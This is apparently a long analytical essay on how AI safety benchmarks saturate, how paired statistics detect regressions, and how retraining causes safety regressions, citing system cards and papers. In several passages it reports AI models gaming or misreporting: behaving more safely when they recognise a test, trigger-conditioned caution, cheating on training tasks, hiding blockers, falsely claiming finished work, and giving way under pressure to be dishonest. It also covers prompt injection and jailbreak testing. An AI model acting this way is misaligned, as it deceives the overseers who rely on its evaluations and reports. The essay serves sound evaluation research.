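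*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only for known risks defined in advance. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that people already anticipate, and only two look for failures that nobody foresaw.

The prompts may also differ from what users write. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Most of those queries were ordinary requests, so this does not show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

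### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, would weaken even a large and varied test set if the model behaved better when it noticed one. Suppose a model fails 1% of prompts in ordinary use, but recognises nine out of ten test prompts as tests and answers those safely. It would then fail only 0.1% of test prompts, and would have a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 prompts in a test. Without evaluation awareness, that chance would be less than 1 in 20,000. If the model recognised every test prompt, adding more prompts of the same kind would not help.

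One safeguard is to run the test on a model known to have the fault and measure how often the test detects it. Kaur recommends this but notes that it will overstate the test's power if the new model recognises the test and the faulty model did not.

A model's pattern of answers can sometimes reveal problems that its total score does not. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be as cautious as possible because they were under evaluation. In some runs, the instruction applied only to one category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared. In those runs, the models gave unlikely combinations of answers, such as passing hard items while failing easy ones. A statistical check, set to flag 10% of ordinary models, flagged 90% of the single-category runs and 97% of the trigger-phrase runs.

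When the models were cautious on every item, the check caught only 35% of runs, because their answers looked like those of a model that was actually safer. Adding a comparison with the same model's earlier ability estimate raised detection to 94–97% for every kind of run. But a developer cannot use that comparison in the same way on a new release, because its ability is expected to have changed. The researchers also had to tell their models to behave differently, and they do not claim that their methods would catch a model that had learned to evade them.

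### How reuse can add power

Giving two releases the same items can make a comparison between them much more precise. Consider an older release that passes 800 of 1,000 items and a newer one that passes 770:

| | Newer release passes | Newer release fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Older release passes** | 740 | 60 |
| **Older release fails** | 30 | 170 |

If the developer had tested the releases on two different random samples of 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be:

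√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000 + 0.77 × 0.23 / 1,000) ≈ 0.018

The difference of 0.03 is about 1.6 times its standard error (z ≈ 1.6). Statisticians conventionally call a difference significant only if z is at least 1.96, so the drop could well be due to chance.

But the releases took the same test, and on 910 of the items they got the same result. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes the standard method for such cases, McNemar's test, which uses only the items on which the two models disagree. If the releases were equally safe, the 90 items would split about evenly. They actually split 60 to 30, which gives:

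z = (60 − 30) / √(60 + 30) ≈ 3.2

This is strong evidence that the newer release is worse on this kind of prompt. To get the same precision from separate samples, the developer would have needed about 3,800 prompts for each release.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains why paired comparisons work. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so comparing them question by question removes the part of the noise that comes from which questions were sampled. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured the benefit on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With separate samples, two models that solve about half the problems must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over several answers per problem as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data come from tests of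 correct answers, so the gain on safety tests may be different.

Averaging helps because many disagreements between two releases are due to chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single reply matched the majority verdict over 20 replies only 92.5% of the time. At that rate, two runs of the same model on 1,000 items would disagree on between 75 and 140 of them. The total of 90 disagreements in the example is therefore unremarkable, but their lopsided split is evidence that the releases differ, since chance disagreements should fall about equally on both sides.

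*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) addresses the false positives that arise when a developer compares many releases on the same test. Ten releases make 45 possible pairs. Even if all ten were equally safe, on average about two pairs would show a significant difference at the usual 5% level, so a developer who tests every pair needs a stricter threshold.

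Pairing has no advantage when both releases pass all 1,000 items, because their results never differ. When only a few results differ, statisticians use an exact version of the test, which needs at least six differences, all in the same direction, to reach significance. So if a release fails only five items, even a perfect successor cannot show a significant improvement in a single run. The test would still detect a significant decline if the successor failed 20 items.

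## What has happened to safety test sets that were reused?

By the end of 2024, new OpenAI models had almost no room to improve on the company's standard refusal test. The test uses requests for content that OpenAI forbids, such as hateful text or advice on committing crimes, and an automated grader judges whether each reply is safe. In OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), GPT-4o and o1-mini scored 0.99, o1-preview scored 0.995 and o1 scored 1.00. A model could get such a score by refusing everything, so OpenAI also measured how often each model answered harmless requests. Those scores were between 0.90 and 0.93, which left more room for improvement.

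OpenAI already had a second, harder set, which its *o3 and o4-mini system card* describes as a collection of "challenge" tests for measuring further progress. OpenAI found that the o1 models did substantially better than GPT-4o on this set, a real difference that the standard set did not reveal because the models' scores there were within one percentage point of GPT-4o's.

In August 2025, OpenAI gave up on the standard set for comparing releases. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the set as "relatively saturated" and no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety, and says OpenAI will soon stop publishing the scores. OpenAI replaced the set with the Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations resembling difficult ones from real use. Most have several turns, and OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly.

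The new set immediately showed differences between models. OpenAI found that GPT-5's fast version did significantly better than GPT-4o in two categories and significantly worse in two others. OpenAI was still using the Production Benchmarks 13 months later, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

### Is the replacement reaching its ceiling too?

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) has the longest series of scores in a single document. The table gives the share of replies that the grader judged safe. The models are OpenAI's "thinking" versions, which reason at length before they answer. Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models.

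| Category | GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | GPT-5.2 (Dec 2025) | GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | GPT-5.5 (Apr 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (Jul 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.940 | 0.934 |
| Nonviolent crime | 0.990 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.962 |
| Hate | 0.808 | 0.927 | 0.943 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Self-harm | 0.926 | 0.961 | 0.987 | 0.917 | 0.945 |
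| Gore | 0.800 | 0.877 | 0.831 | 0.800 | 0.708 |
| Sexual content | 0.933 | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.944 | 0.948 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.916 | 0.948 | 0.966 | 0.938 | 0.973 |

Sol scores above 0.93 in seven of the eight categories. Nonviolent crime is nearly saturated: no model in the table fails more than 1.3% of conversations, and an updated Sol scored 0.997 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. But unlike the standard set, this set as a whole has not reached near-perfect scores. Between GPT-5.1 and Sol, scores rose in four categories and fell in the other four. The unweighted average of the eight rose from 0.916 with GPT-5.1 to 0.954 with GPT-5.4, then fell to 0.930 with Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra's results are equal to or better than Sol's.

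Some of the perfect scores rest on very few conversations. In the cards from April to July 2026, every extremism score below 1.000 is 0.925, 0.943, 0.962 or 0.981, which matches four, three, two or one failures out of 53. The November 2025 scores were 0.922, 0.978 and 0.989, which match seven, two and one failures out of 90. So the category has probably shrunk from 90 conversations to 53. If so, a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5.5% on conversations of this kind. GPT-5.5's drop from 1.000 to 0.925 would be four failures, and the exact paired test needs at least six for significance.

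OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) applies that paired test to the company's faster models. Between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, the score for gore fell from 0.867 to 0.703 and the score for sexual content from 0.857 to 0.806, both significant declines. The score for hate fell further than the one for sexual content, from 0.904 to 0.827, but that decline was not significant. The Production Benchmarks can therefore still reveal a decline, whereas the standard set could hardly have revealed a small one. In the smaller categories, though, a release's score can fall several points without good evidence of a real change.

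### One model, three different scores

The table above has a more serious problem. OpenAI retests some older models for each new card, and the results can differ a great deal from those it published before. These are the scores of GPT-5.1 Thinking in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026):

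| Category | November 2025 | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent crime | 0.860 | 0.837 | 0.990 |
| Violent crime | 0.934 | 0.959 | 0.955 |
| Violence (later renamed gore) | 0.930 | 0.855 | 0.800 |
| Hate | 0.839 | 0.841 | 0.808 |
| Harassment | 0.747 | 0.706 | 0.706 |
| Sexual content | 0.895 | 0.934 | 0.933 |

GPT-5.1 failed 16% of the conversations about nonviolent crime in March and 1% in April. In the March card, OpenAI reported a significant improvement in this category, from 0.923 for GPT-5.2 to 1.000 for GPT-5.4. In April, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a score of 0.993 and GPT-5.4 the same 1.000, so nearly all of the improvement had disappeared.

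OpenAI says such shifts occur because the comparison scores come from the latest versions of the older models, and because it changes its policies, graders and datasets. In July, it began warning readers that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. The blogger thezvi complains in *GPT-5.6*, a review of the July card, that such changes make it hard to know whether a given score is good.

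The warning may be too weak, because even the columns within the July table may not be comparable. OpenAI says there that it merged the harassment category into hate. Yet all the scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in the table, including hate, are the same as in April, before the merger, while seven of GPT-5.5's eight scores changed. Most likely, OpenAI copied the older columns and retested only GPT-5.5. If so, the hate scores that rise from 0.943 to 1.000 come from two different tests, and the safest comparison in the table is between GPT-5.5 and the GPT-5.6 models.

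The hate category also shows how a grading fault can create a false ceiling. GPT-5.5 first scored 0.868 on it. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translations. A model that behaved perfectly would have kept failing those items, and a reader might have mistaken the stalled score for a lasting weakness in the models. By July, GPT-5.5's score was 1.000.

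These changes are mostly sensible, since a developer that discovers a faulty grader should fix it. But they mean that "Production Benchmarks" now refers to a series of related tests, so scores for new and earlier models are comparable only if the developer reruns the earlier models on the current version.

### Why a set built from failures flatters the next model

OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around conversations that its models were getting wrong. This makes a test difficult, but it also biases the comparison between the model whose failures were used and its successor.

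Suppose two models are equally safe, and each gives a bad reply in 400 of the same 10,000 conversations. Both fail on 160 of those conversations, and each fails on another 240 that the other handles well. If the developer builds a test from the older model's 400 failures, the older model scores 0% and the newer one 60%. The test leaves out the 240 conversations where only the newer model fails. If the developer had used the newer model's failures instead, the scores would have been reversed.

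Chance adds to the effect, since some conversations get into the set only because the old model happened to fail when it was tested. A conversation that goes wrong one time in five will probably go well on the next run, even if the developer has changed nothing. This is regression to the mean. It also raises the old model's score on a rerun, so a developer can reduce this part of the bias by running both models again, but that doesn't address the 240 missing failures.

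Comparing two later models is fairer, because the test set was not built from either model's failures. But if the developer keeps adding the latest model's mistakes, the bias returns with each release.

A jump of this kind came in October 2025, when OpenAI added tests for mental health and emotional reliance, again built around cases that existing models handled badly. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 Instant's mental health score rose from 0.251 in the August version to 0.944 in the October version, and its emotional reliance score rose from 0.688 to 0.986. The company had updated the model for exactly these conversations, so much of the gain is probably real, but nobody can tell from the scores how much of it comes from the choice of test items.

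The items may also favour newer models. OpenAI writes that they are typically very long conversations whose earlier turns contain undesired replies from past models. An old model has to recover from mistakes like its own, but those replies may be unlike what a new model would write.

For the next release, OpenAI also had evidence from early trials with real users. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking on the benchmark (0.785 against 0.812) but did better in the trials, a result in which OpenAI had high statistical confidence. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the benchmark covers cases close to the worst and the trials cover ordinary use. Still, a reader who saw only the benchmark would have concluded that the model had become worse.

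In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had improved most on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, where GPT-5.1's scores had been lower. A developer would work hardest on those categories, but regression to the mean would also produce the largest gains there even if the developer had done nothing.

OpenAI acknowledges the bias in a newer test, a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training) that it assembled for Astra. Attacker models wrote these prompts to defeat past GPT models, so OpenAI notes that lower scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are to be expected. By the same reasoning, Astra scored high partly because the prompts weren't written to defeat it. OpenAI does have better evidence than this set, including attacks that adapt to Astra's replies.

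### Other tests that reached the top

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page that a model will read. One of OpenAI's tests planted such instructions in "connectors", which link a model to services such as email. OpenAI drew the test from the same data that it used for training. It reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking resisted 78.1% of these attacks, GPT-5.2 resisted 97.9% and GPT-5.4 resisted 99.8%. The Instant models' score rose from 56.1% to 99.2% in a single release and stayed there for two more.

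With Astra, OpenAI dropped this test and a similar one for search and function calls because recent models had saturated them. It kept newer tests, introduced with GPT-5.6 two months earlier, in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red tries to manipulate the model. These are already nearly saturated. Resistance to hidden instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Astra scored 99.99% on the instruction-hierarchy test, in which a user tries to override instructions from the developer or OpenAI, and OpenAI describes that test as saturated too.

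A replacement test can also be nearly saturated from the start. Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI introduced simulated conversations about mental health, in which an artificial user responds to whatever the model writes. It wanted a harder test in areas where earlier ones had become saturated. But OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Instant, which predates the test, scored 1.000 on mental health. GPT-5.3 Instant also scored 1.000, and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.999. The self-harm part of the test is less saturated, with scores of 0.976, 0.924 and 0.913 for the three models.

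In other cases OpenAI has kept a test despite scores near the maximum, or removed one for a different reason. It still tests replies to harmful requests that combine text and images, although it reports scores of at least 0.966 in all four categories for every model from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6. It had reported 1.000 for every model in both cards on a fifth category, attack planning, but says it removed that category because it overlapped with other content tests. It also stopped using two tests of whether a model's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour, because the grading was unreliable. A test's removal from a system card therefore does not show that models had mastered it.

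Scores on HealthBench Consensus, part of the HealthBench set of 5,000 conversations about health, may have reached a ceiling below 100%. OpenAI reports scores of 95.6, 95.0, 94.4, 96.3 and 95.6 for five successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The same models scored between 25 and 35 on HealthBench Hard, so they still had much room to improve on health conversations. The Consensus scores may be flat because the remaining failures reflect disputable grading, or because all five models share a real weakness. Someone would have to read the failed replies to tell which.

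Trends in HealthBench scores can also mislead. Longer answers tend to earn more points, so OpenAI began adjusting for length in April 2026. Without the adjustment, GPT-5.1 scores 64.2 and GPT-5.5 scores 58.4, but GPT-5.1's answers are nearly twice as long. With the adjustment, GPT-5.5 leads by 56.5 to 50.9.

### Measuring saturation across 60 benchmarks

OpenAI decided for itself when its tests were saturated. Akhtar and colleagues wanted a definition that anyone could apply to published scores. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that maximum, they call the benchmark stagnated.

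Their index starts from the five best scores on a benchmark, written as fractions from s₁ (the highest) to s₅. For a benchmark with n items, they estimate the random error in each score:

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / √n )

The usual formula divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root instead, so that a few benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of items do not dominate the results. They then combine the errors of the first and fifth scores, express the gap between those scores as a multiple R of the combined error, and convert R into an index S between 0 and 1:

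SE(gap) = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE(gap)

S = e^(−R²)

If the five models' scores are close together, R is close to 0 and S is close to 1. One of their examples is MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, on which the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. The combined error is 0.034, so R = 0.010 / 0.034 ≈ 0.30 and S ≈ 0.92. They call an S of 0.7 or more high and 0.9 or more very high.

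By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were very high. This count depends heavily on the square root. With the usual formula, the combined error for MATH-500 would be 0.007 and its index about 0.14, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them remained in the same one of five saturation bands. The index is therefore better for comparing the saturation of two benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

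The index also doesn't separate saturation from stagnation, because its formula contains no estimate of the highest attainable score other than the best score so far. LiveBench, whose makers regularly update its questions, gets an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. This is evidence that new questions don't always distinguish the best models.

Akhtar and colleagues then looked for features that saturated benchmarks share. If the plateau effect applies, older benchmarks should be saturated more often. High saturation was found in 54.5% of benchmarks older than five years and 42.9% of those less than two years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a regression on several features, age and the number of items had the most consistent effects. The team suggests that developers gradually optimise for a fixed target, but notes that its data cannot establish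 the cause. Scores on old tests would also rise if models had simply improved in general.

Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of the formula, in which more items mean a smaller error and so a lower index. If MATH-500 had 50,000 problems and the same five scores, its index would fall from 0.92 to 0.42. Larger sets still have a real advantage, because they can distinguish models that smaller ones cannot.

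Private benchmarks, whose items or answers outsiders cannot see, were no less saturated than public ones. But there were only four private benchmarks, against 56 public ones, so a substantial benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. There is also little reason to expect privacy to reduce saturation, because hiding the items makes them harder to memorise but doesn't stop models from becoming good at the task. Having experts write the items did seem to help, although the expert-written sets also differed in age from the others.

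Very little of this evidence concerns safety. Of the 60 benchmarks, only AIR-Bench is plainly a safety test. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, is a borderline case and has a moderate index of 0.55. The team chose benchmarks that had public leaderboards and, in most cases, appeared in at least five developers' reports, so an in-house set such as the Production Benchmarks could not have qualified. The study supports the general claim that benchmarks often stop separating the best models, but how quickly this happens to safety sets remains largely unmeasured.

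### A solved problem or a used-up test?

Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news, because when every leading model passes a test, models may have mastered the task it measures. OpenAI's standard refusal set is a plausible example, since the company's later models refuse nearly all plain requests for forbidden content, as they were trained to do.

Estimates from real use are consistent with this. OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final reply to each, and graded the new replies. In each of 11 categories of forbidden content, more than 99.95% of the replies were acceptable. The conversations were broadly representative of ordinary use, and OpenAI had not selected them for difficulty, so the estimates avoid the bias of a test set built from failures.

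The opposite reading is that the standard set had run out of questions that could expose a model's failures. When OpenAI published the GPT-5 card, its recent models had near-perfect scores on that set. Yet OpenAI found that GPT-5 Thinking gave unsafe replies in 13.5% of the Production Benchmarks' conversations about nonviolent crime and 18.5% of those about harassment. OpenAI had chosen these conversations for their difficulty, so the rates don't estimate how often the model fails in general, but they do show that serious failures had gone undiscovered despite near-perfect scores on plain requests.

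Both readings are correct for the standard set. The models had largely learned to refuse plain requests, so OpenAI could no longer use the set to tell which model was safer.

A safety test can mislead about how a new model's behavior will change even when scores are still below the maximum. In July, OpenAI used replayed conversations to forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would differ from GPT-5.5 in use. It predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, although Sol scored slightly better than GPT-5.5 on the benchmark for that category. The forecast showed no significant change in gore, although the benchmark score for gore had dropped by nine points. However, OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold of 10% and did not correct for testing many categories, so one of the forecast's two significant results could well be chance.

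A test of attacks requires a much higher score to count as "solved" than a test of ordinary requests, because an attacker can keep trying. Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden instructions. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000. At 99.99% resistance, the chance over 1,000 attempts would still be about 10%. Real attempts, like prompts written from one template, are not independent, but a persistent attacker can also learn from each failure. In its test of jailbreaks that unfold over a conversation, OpenAI therefore counts a model as successful only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed. A model that looks almost perfect on single attempts can still fail that test often, so OpenAI can use it to compare releases after the average score has reached the top.

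## What changes when a model is retrained instead of patched?

A programmer fixes the car-park program by editing a few lines. A language model has no lines of code that deal with poisons or stalking. Its developer usually changes how it answers questions about them by training it further, which also adjusts the weights it uses for everything else. Some of the assumptions about fixes that support expecting a plateau in software therefore do not hold for training.

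### Five premises of the comparison

Suppose programmers keep the same test suite and fix the bugs it exposes. If each fix affects only the faulty part of the program, tests that passed before will still pass, and rerunning the suite will reveal few new bugs. If the program also has no access to the tests, it can pass them only by doing what they check.

| Premise | Patched program | Retrained model |
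|---|---|---|
| The test stays the same | yes, apart from repairs | yes, if the developer keeps the prompts and the grader |
| Failures get fixed | usually | usually, though often they only become rarer |
| A fix is local | mostly | no, because behaviours share weights |
| Untouched parts keep working | mostly, except where features share code | no part is sure to be untouched |
| The program has no access to the tests | yes | not always, because test items can get into training data and models may recognise tests |

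The first premise holds only while the developer keeps the tests the same. OpenAI has changed its graders and datasets between releases, as its three different scores for GPT-5.1 show. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a more stable suite. Anthropic had changed only one set of single prompts since the previous release, to cover more requests for practical help with violence. In its longer tests, however, only the scenario is fixed. A Claude model plays the user and replies to what the tested model says, so no two releases face quite the same conversation.

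A stored scenario can also stop working properly when a more capable model attempts it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports this problem in training tasks. Anthropic audited the simulated computer tasks it used for training and flagged about half because they rewarded cheating or left an opening for it. Older models had been unable to find these openings, and Anthropic had not rechecked the tasks with newer models. The same could happen to a safety test whose text has not changed.

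The second premise, that failures get fixed, is roughly true of models. A programmer can usually change the code so that a failing test passes on every run, but training may only reduce a failure from one reply in five to one in fifty. Some known failures persist or return. Anthropic had criticised earlier models for suggesting substitute behaviours to people who harm themselves, advice that clinicians dispute. Mythos 5 gave this advice more often than its predecessor, and Mythos 5.1 gave it less often than Mythos 5.

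### Why a fix to a model is not local

In training, a computer repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the model's error on a batch of examples. Let L be that error and η the size of the step. Let s be some other behaviour, such as the probability that the model refuses a question about stalking. In the simplest form of training, one small step changes s by about:

Δs ≈ −η (∇s · ∇L)

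The symbols ∇s and ∇L stand for lists of numbers that record how strongly s and L depend on each weight. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the product. It is zero if the two behaviours depend on entirely different weights, or if the effects cancel. Otherwise, a training step on one behaviour also shifts the other, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

Developers rely on this spillover when they train a model to refuse some questions about poisons, hoping it will also refuse questions it has never seen. But they cannot easily control which other behavior it affects. When Anthropic trained models on near-copies of its blackmail scenarios, the benefit hardly carried over to other tests.

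Retraining can spread harm much further than a patch can. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave almost none. A developer who thought the training changed only coding would have had no reason to test the model on those questions.

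### Forgetting in neural networks

Researchers have known since the 1980s that a neural network can lose an old skill while learning a new one. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on sums that involved adding one, then on sums that involved adding two. The network rapidly lost the old sums as it learned the new ones. The second round of training did not reward correct answers to the old sums, so nothing kept the weights near the values that produced those answers.

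One remedy for forgetting is to mix old examples into the new training data. Another, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017), is to penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for the earlier task. The first protects a skill only if the developer has kept data that represent it, and the second only if the developer has measured which weights the skill depends on.

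Further training can weaken safety behaviour too. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues briefly trained Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. The share of harmful test requests that got a fully harmful reply rose from 0.3% to about 16%.

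That figure can't be used to predict how much a new Claude or GPT model will forget. The model tested is old and small by current standards, and its extra training contained no examples of safe refusals, which developers normally include. Still, the model became less safe without anyone in the experiment trying to make it so, whereas a programmer who adds a recipe feature to a chat program does not expect it to stop blocking threats.

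### A prompt passed last time can fail this time

Google could use its map of code dependencies to tell which tests a change was unlikely to break. A developer who has retrained a model has no comparable map, and the model may fail a prompt about medicines after training meant to improve how it handles spreadsheets.

Pretraining a new model is most comparable to rewriting a program from scratch. Developers would normally keep the old tests after a rewrite, since they are one of the few records of what the program is supposed to do. AI developers have the same reason to keep their old benchmark prompts when they pretrain a new model.

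In the earlier example of two releases, the newer one failed 60 items that the older one had passed. Yan and colleagues, who studied updates to image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), call such changes negative flips. A release can have negative flips even if its total score rises, so to find them a developer needs the results for each item from several runs of both models.

Losses can also be concentrated in one category. Suppose a set has 50 prompts in each of 16 categories, and a model handles 99% of prompts safely in every category. After retraining, its failure rate rises to 10% on stalking and stays the same elsewhere. The overall score falls by only about half a percentage point. But if the developer investigates every category with three or more failures, they have an 89% chance of catching the problem. When nothing has changed, this rule still raises a false alarm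 in at least one category about 20% of the time, so the developer should follow up an alarm with more prompts.

This is a good argument for rerunning even a saturated set, provided it is large enough in each category. It is harder to establish how often old prompts catch something, because developers mostly publish average scores instead of the history of each prompt. Outsiders therefore cannot draw the kind of curve Feldt drew for Ericsson's tests.

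### Regressions that reruns caught

Anthropic's system cards contain several cases. Fable and Mythos models with the same number have the same weights, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The scores below are the share of acceptable replies when the models run without Anthropic's standard system prompt, a set of written instructions.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model | Larger than chance? |
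|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversations about suicide and self-harm | Mythos Preview: 70% (±13) | Mythos 5: 54% (±14) | not clearly (z ≈ 1.6) |
| The same conversations | Sonnet 4.6: 74% (±9) | Mythos 5: 54% (±14) | yes (z ≈ 2.4) |
| Single harmful requests, all topics | Fable 5: 96.94% (±0.21) | Fable 5.1: 94.67% (±0.73) | yes (z ≈ 5.9) |
| Single risky requests about disordered eating | Fable 5: 97.88% (±0.67) | Fable 5.1: 95.69% (±0.96) | yes (z ≈ 3.7) |
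| Long conversations about child safety | Fable 5: 88% (±5) | Fable 5.1: 84% (±6) | no (z ≈ 1.0) |

These z values depend on the assumptions that Anthropic's margins are 95% intervals and that the results are independent. The margins for the self-harm test are about the size expected from 50 conversations with each Mythos model. Independence is doubtful if many conversations come from the same scenario or the same prompts appear in several languages. This problem would affect the comparison with Sonnet 4.6 most. Searching a system card for the largest drop will also sometimes turn up one that is due to chance.

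For self-harm, Anthropic also had better evidence than the score. Its policy experts read the conversations and judged Mythos 5 slightly weaker overall than Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 more often suggested substitutes for self-harm and more often brought up a diagnosis, such as depression, that the user had not mentioned, but it was less likely to agree with a despairing user that nothing would ever change. The drop in score from Mythos Preview was within the range of chance, but the fixed test gave the experts conversations to compare, and their reading made the regression credible.

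Fable 5 scored 58%, which was not meaningfully better than Mythos 5. Before releasing it, Anthropic added instructions to the system prompt on claude.ai, its consumer service, where the model scored 96%. Adding instructions is closer to a software patch than retraining is, because it doesn't change the weights and Anthropic can remove the instructions at any time. However, they don't apply to products that customers build on the model without them. A system prompt is also not certain to help. On the child-safety conversations, Sonnet 4.6 scored 92% without a system prompt and 85% on claude.ai.

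The share of unacceptable replies to single requests rose from about 3.1% for Fable 5 to 5.3% for Fable 5.1, which is a small change in percentage points but a large one relative to the starting rate. Anthropic traces most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and another recent model, Opus 5, to questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 would refuse the explicit request, then give related practical details as harm reduction. Anthropic grades such replies strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use. On claude.ai, the two Fable models scored nearly the same, at 99.54% for Fable 5 and 99.53% for Fable 5.1.

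Anthropic describes the disordered-eating results as comparable, but the failure rate roughly doubled, from 2.1% to 4.3%. An average over all topics would have shown little of this increase. Some of Anthropic's longer tests showed larger changes, with acceptable behaviour falling from 96% to 73% in conversations about tracking and surveillance, and from 94% to 73% in those about biological weapons. Even with only 50 conversations per model in each category, drops of this size would be unlikely to arise by chance. Anthropic's production safeguards reduced these problems, but they remained in the model's weights.

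Whether a model has regressed can depend on which older model serves as the baseline. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, AI models hold simulated conversations with the tested model and grade its behaviour. Mythos 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour but better than Mythos 5, its direct predecessor. It went along with misuse more readily than Opus 5, but was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit restrictions or falsely claim that it had finished a task. Anthropic calls the overall decline from Opus 5 slight, so it is weak evidence of a real regression.

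Honesty under pressure declined more clearly. On MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs when pushed, Mythos 5.1 was honest in 85% of cases, compared with 91% for Mythos 5 and 95% for Opus 5. A single misalignment score would have hidden this decline because the model had improved in other ways.

In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, that had blocked their work. At least one of these two tests, "Blocker Deception", was a rerun. It appears in both OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an OpenAI update from the month before.

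The size of the change is less certain. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a report by the news site The New Stack that Astra had become twice as likely to hide coding failures, but notes that the headline leaves out what Astra was compared with. The starting rate also matters. With 1,000 separate tasks per model, an increase from 1% to 2% would just miss statistical significance, while an increase from 10% to 20% would be clearly significant. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions, which is another repair made outside the weights.

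In an older case, Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on two automated safety tests, by 4.1% for text prompts and 9.6% for prompts with images. Google attributed part of the decline to false alarms by the grader, but acknowledged that the model sometimes produced forbidden content when users explicitly asked for it. The new model also followed instructions more faithfully, including ones it should have refused, which would be a plain example of spillover from an improvement. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told TechCrunch that Google had given too little detail about the violations for outside analysts to judge their severity.

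A lower score is not always a regression. GPT-6 Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on hateful content in a test that combines text and images, but OpenAI found the difference was not statistically significant.

### Old jailbreaks as regression tests

OpenAI also uses regression tests in the software tester's sense. According to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company checks that the model withstands jailbreaks found in previous testing periods, then runs new rounds of attacks with its latest automated attackers.

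In the fixed set of jailbreaks that OpenAI assembled for Astra, half of the prompts in each test came from an attacker model whose work OpenAI had kept out of the training data. If Astra had learned only to resist the attackers it trained against, it should have done noticeably worse on this half. OpenAI reports high refusal rates across the tests and takes Astra's success against other unfamiliar attackers as promising evidence that its resistance generalises.

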